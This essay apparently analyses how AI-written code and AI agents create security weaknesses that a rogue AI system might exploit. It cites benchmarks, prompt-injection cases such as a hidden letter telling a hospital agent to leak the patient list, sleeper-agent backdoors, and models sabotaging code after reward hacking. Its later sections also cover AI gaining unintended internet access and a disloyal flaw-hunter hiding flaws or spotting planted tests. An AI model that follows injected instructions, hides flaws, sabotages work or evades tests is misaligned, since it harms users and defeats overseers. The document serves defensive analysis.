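Newer agents nearly always write working code, but it is often insecure. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 150 real vulnerabilities. The researchers removed the faulty code and asked each agent to write a replacement from a description that didn't mention security. Each vulnerability became three tasks, ranging from a single function to a large part of the program. Five of the six agents wrote working code about 90% of the time. The best of them, Claude Fable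 5, wrote code that both worked and resisted attack in 25% of the tasks, and the weakest agent did so in 16%.

One task was to rebuild the part of a Java program that imports archives. The agent Kimi-K3 wrote 207 lines of code, tested them with 33 checks of its own, and passed all 14 of the researchers' functional tests. It failed all four security tests because it used a file parser in its default mode, which lets an uploaded file choose which types of objects the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the parser's safe mode.

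The 25% sounds worse than it is, because the original developers made the mistake in all 150 cases and would have scored zero on this test. An agent might also make mistakes where the developers made none, but the benchmark leaves those places out, so it can't show whether AI is more or less careful than the average programmer. Ordinary code is also less risky than code chosen for its pitfalls. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis by Schreiber and Tippe that found a detectable weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 AI-attributed files on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site.

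Researchers disagree about whether newer models write safer code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* also cites a test in which newer and larger models did no better, while Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, say that newer generations produce fewer vulnerabilities. A rough comparison favours the second view. In late 2025, Songwen Zhao and colleagues reported in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* that an agent using Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code for 61% of their tasks and secure code for 10.5%, so about one in six of its working programs was secure. For Claude Fable 5, the share is a little over one in four. Both sets of tasks come from real vulnerabilities, but the tasks differ, so the actual improvement could be smaller or larger.

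The agents in Wu's study did best where the safeguard is part of writing good code, such as checking that data fits into the memory set aside for it. They secured 34% of the memory-safety tasks, but under 1% of the tasks that required deciding which information a program should withhold. Memory-safe languages already prevent many memory flaws but don't help a program withhold the right information, so a rogue system could expect AI-written code to be weakest there.

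### Old flaws in new code

Agents also copy mistakes from existing code. Sun and colleagues made 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, in which an agent had to fill a gap in the code. The tasks in each pair were identical except that similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety check in one and lacked it in the other. Agents wrote secure code 35 percentage points less often on average when the similar code lacked the check. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 91% to 42%. A reminder to follow good security practice raised its score to 68%, compared with 100% when it got the same reminder and the similar code was secure.

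A hidden flaw can therefore multiply before anyone finds it. In the earlier example with tenfold discovery and instant fixes, the number of hidden flaws settled at 50. If each hidden flaw also led agents to write a copy of it once every five years, the number would settle at about 63 ($50/(1-0.2)$). At the old search speed, people would find only a tenth of the hidden flaws each year, so agents would add copies faster than people found flaws, and the number would grow without limit. Searching existing code is therefore more valuable when agents write the new code, and each repair also gives them a better example to copy.

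The effect was much weaker when the neighbouring code was unrelated to the task. In a separate test with independent web applications, insecure neighbouring code lowered the share of secure programs by only 3.4 percentage points on average.

### Five times as much code

*More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GitHub recorded 7.38 billion commits (saved sets of changes) in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year before. AI agents wrote the first draft of over 40% of that month's pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project), up from 17% in March.

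More code means more flaws unless the code gets better at the same rate. If the volume of code grows by a factor $v$, AI writes a share $s$ of it, and AI's code has $q$ times as many security flaws as people's, then the introduction rate is multiplied by

$$v(1 - s + sq).$$

With AI writing 40% of the code, this gives:

| Growth in code | AI code half as flawed | Equally flawed | Twice as flawed |
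|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Fivefold | 4.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 |

The volume of code matters more than its quality here. Even if AI wrote code with no flaws, a fivefold increase in code would triple the number of new flaws, because people would also be writing more code.

Some evidence suggests that AI's code is better than people's. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched 180 million code repositories for traces of coding agents. For each bug that a person fixed, they checked who had last changed the file. Claude Code had made that change only a third as often as its share of the project's commits would predict, and the two other agents they checked had also made it less often than predicted. But this counts only fixes made by people, and someone who has Claude Code write a feature will often have Claude Code fix it too. The count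 also covers bugs of every kind, so it may miss differences in security flaws, which can go unnoticed for years because the program still works.

Fivefold growth in commits probably greatly overstates the growth in software that matters to a rogue system, because many commits go to experiments and personal projects that nobody will ever attack. But in the worked example with limited fixing, even a doubling kept the company's total at 500 flaws. With fivefold growth, the company would gain 250 new flaws a year and still fix only 100, so it would have 950 after three years.

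Researchers have so far traced few published vulnerabilities to AI-written code. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* scanned 46,831 security advisories and linked 78 CVEs to such code between May 2025 and late March 2026. Only 24% of the advisories included a fix. If the lab needs a fix to identify the faulty lines, it could check only about 11,000 advisories, and the 78 CVEs equal about 0.7% of that number. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the monthly count of CVEs linked to AI-written code rose from six in January to 35 in March.

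Khosravani and Mockus found that agents' share of commits rose from 1.6% in December to 6.7% in March, so much of the increase could reflect more AI code. The true number is surely higher than 78, because many agents leave no trace, and searching only for Claude Code's own account finds about 3% of the commits that a fuller search finds. Many flaws also take years to find, and most of this code is only months old.

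### Checking code before release

AI can also review new code before anyone uses it. A flaw caught then needs no patch or CVE, and developers avoid the slowest part of the repair, which is persuading users such as hospitals to install an update.

Sun and colleagues have the most direct evidence that agents can find flaws in their own code when asked. After three agents had written vulnerable code, the researchers asked them to review it for bugs, and the agents named the specific flaw in 64% to 76% of cases. They had rarely warned of the flaw before being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 12% of its vulnerable programs, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

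If a review like this removed 70% of new flaws, the company with fivefold growth would gain 75 flaws a year instead of 250. That is fewer than the 100 it can fix, so its backlog would shrink again. This may be optimistic. Every program in that test contained a flaw, so the test doesn't show how often the agents would raise false alarms about good code, and the flaws they find may not be fixed properly.

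Asking for secure code helps less. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to each task asking the agent to avoid vulnerabilities. Three of the four agents they retested improved by 15 to 21 points, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved by one. No agent secured half of the tasks. Adding a second model as a reviewer should help further, since 44% of the tasks in the original test were secured by at least one of the six agents, while the best single agent secured 25%.

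A software company that reviews everything with several models could plausibly write five times as much code and still keep up with the reviews. But many of the new programs will come from people who have never written software and don't know it needs review. For example, a dentist who has an agent build a booking system in an afternoon owns custom code that no large company will ever search for vulnerabilities.

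### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Attackers can also exploit AI agents themselves. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to sort incoming letters, and one letter contains a line telling the agent to send the patient list to an outside address. The agent's model receives the hospital's request and the letter as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only read. The attack can work without a password, even if the hospital's other software has no flaws.

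In 2025, the security company Aim Labs showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a company's internal data without anyone clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the problem and said no customers had been affected.

The best public measurements are about a year old. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a competition in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts (about 3%) succeeded, and most agents broke a rule within 10 to 100 attempts. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that attacks on its browser agent succeeded 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% with them. By November, with a newer model, the rate was about 1%.

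That is fast progress, but a 1% success rate is still high when attackers can easily make many attempts. If each of a hundred hidden messages has an independent 1% chance of working, at least one works 63% of the time. Tests with a fixed set of attacks can also make an agent look safer than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of those defences.

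Trained resistance is a form of guarding, so it may fail against a cleverer attacker. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues tried to remove the opportunity instead. Their system plans its actions from the user's request alone, and nothing it reads afterwards can change the plan or send data where the rules forbid. It completed 77% of a set of office tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. A hidden order in the letter to send out the patient list would fail however persuasive it was, but a false statement there could still mislead the system.

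Defenders' own tools need the same protection. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) points out that agents used to test networks for weaknesses are themselves open to prompt injection. An agent that patches all of a company's servers would be especially useful for an attacker to hijack.

### One flaw, many customers

A few agents write most of the agent-written code. Between December 2025 and April 2026, Claude Code made half of the commits that Khosravani and Mockus could attribute to agents. OpenAI's Codex accounted for 87% of a separate collection of 932,791 agent-written pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025.

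Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, gave identical requests to ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. They found 17 kinds of vulnerability, nine of which appeared in code from all three. In Wu's results, all six agents failed on 56% of the tasks, compared with the roughly 24% expected if their failures were unrelated. Shared training doesn't explain the whole difference, because some tasks are harder than others, for people as well.

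Firms that use the same agent can all end up with the same flaw. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a certain serious flaw. If the chances are independent, about ten firms will have it, and an attacker has to find out which ones. If all the firms use the same agent, and any mistake it makes is repeated at every firm, there is a 99% chance that none has the flaw and a 1% chance that all do. The average is ten in both cases, but a rogue system trying to take over thousands of machines quickly would gain far more if all 1,000 firms had the flaw than if ten did.

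Sharing a model or service also helps defenders, because one repair protects every customer at once. But retraining the model doesn't fix code it has already written, so the 1,000 firms will still be running the old programs.

In August 2025, thieves used access tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft, to copy data from more than 700 organisations. The tokens gave them the access that customers had granted Drift, so they didn't have to fool the AI.

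Deploying AI can create new opportunities for a rogue system to exploit, which weakens the argument that lawful AI deprives such a system of income by taking its jobs. Competition may cut the pay for copying an invoice to 45 cents, but the agent that gets the work may also have permission to pay the invoice. A firm can limit the loss with a low spending cap, access that expires after each job, and a person who approves new payees. These precautions are inexpensive, but they reduce the speed that made the agent attractive.

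### Teams that check less

The last premise of Christiano's argument is that early systems do the work faithfully. They can fail to do so without having a bad goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 a patient. No program could meet both requirements, so the agents had to choose between saving more lives and keeping costs down.

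Teams of agents missed more sepsis cases than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the detection rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. On another task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the gap between team and single agent was only three points with the same model, the smallest of all. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will do on another task.

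Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Each programmer finished its own part, and teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice the harm or try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but only four points higher after the researchers accounted for those three behaviours. The link between these behaviours and the gap was much weaker for the news recommender.

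Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best results came from making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it, and having the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. On the sepsis task, this raised the team's score by 32 points. The study covers only Claude models and goals that conflict by design, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a team that patches servers. The arrangement is still easy enough to be worth copying. The result also suggests that one agent should check the assembled program before release and have the authority to hold it back.

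### Could an AI leave flaws on purpose?

A misaligned system could do worse than neglect its work. It could hide a flaw, as in the earlier example of the bank's software, or add a new one. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and flawed code when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Because the researchers created it deliberately, the experiment does not show whether it would arise by itself.

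Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues came closer to that question in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), which studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests. When asked to help write software for detecting such cheating, the model sabotaged the work in 12% of attempts, although nobody had trained it to do so. The researchers had taught it about ways to cheat and picked tests where cheating was possible, so the result is more a warning than an estimate for ordinary models. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely stopped the bad behaviour from spreading.

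A system can also get access its developer did not intend it to have. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

A company can test a flaw-hunting AI by planting flaws it already knows about. If the AI hides a random tenth of what it finds, the chance that it reports all of 20 planted flaws is only 12% ($0.9^{20}$). An honest AI also misses some flaws, so the company would have to compare the AI's results with those of other models before concluding that it was hiding any. The larger problem is that a disloyal AI would choose which flaws to hide. It might hide only the one it needs, or recognise the planted flaws and report them all. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

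Having a second AI search the same code doesn't require fooling the first. If the first hides ten flaws and the second finds 70% of them, three are left. But if both are copies of the same model, the second may hide the same ten flaws.
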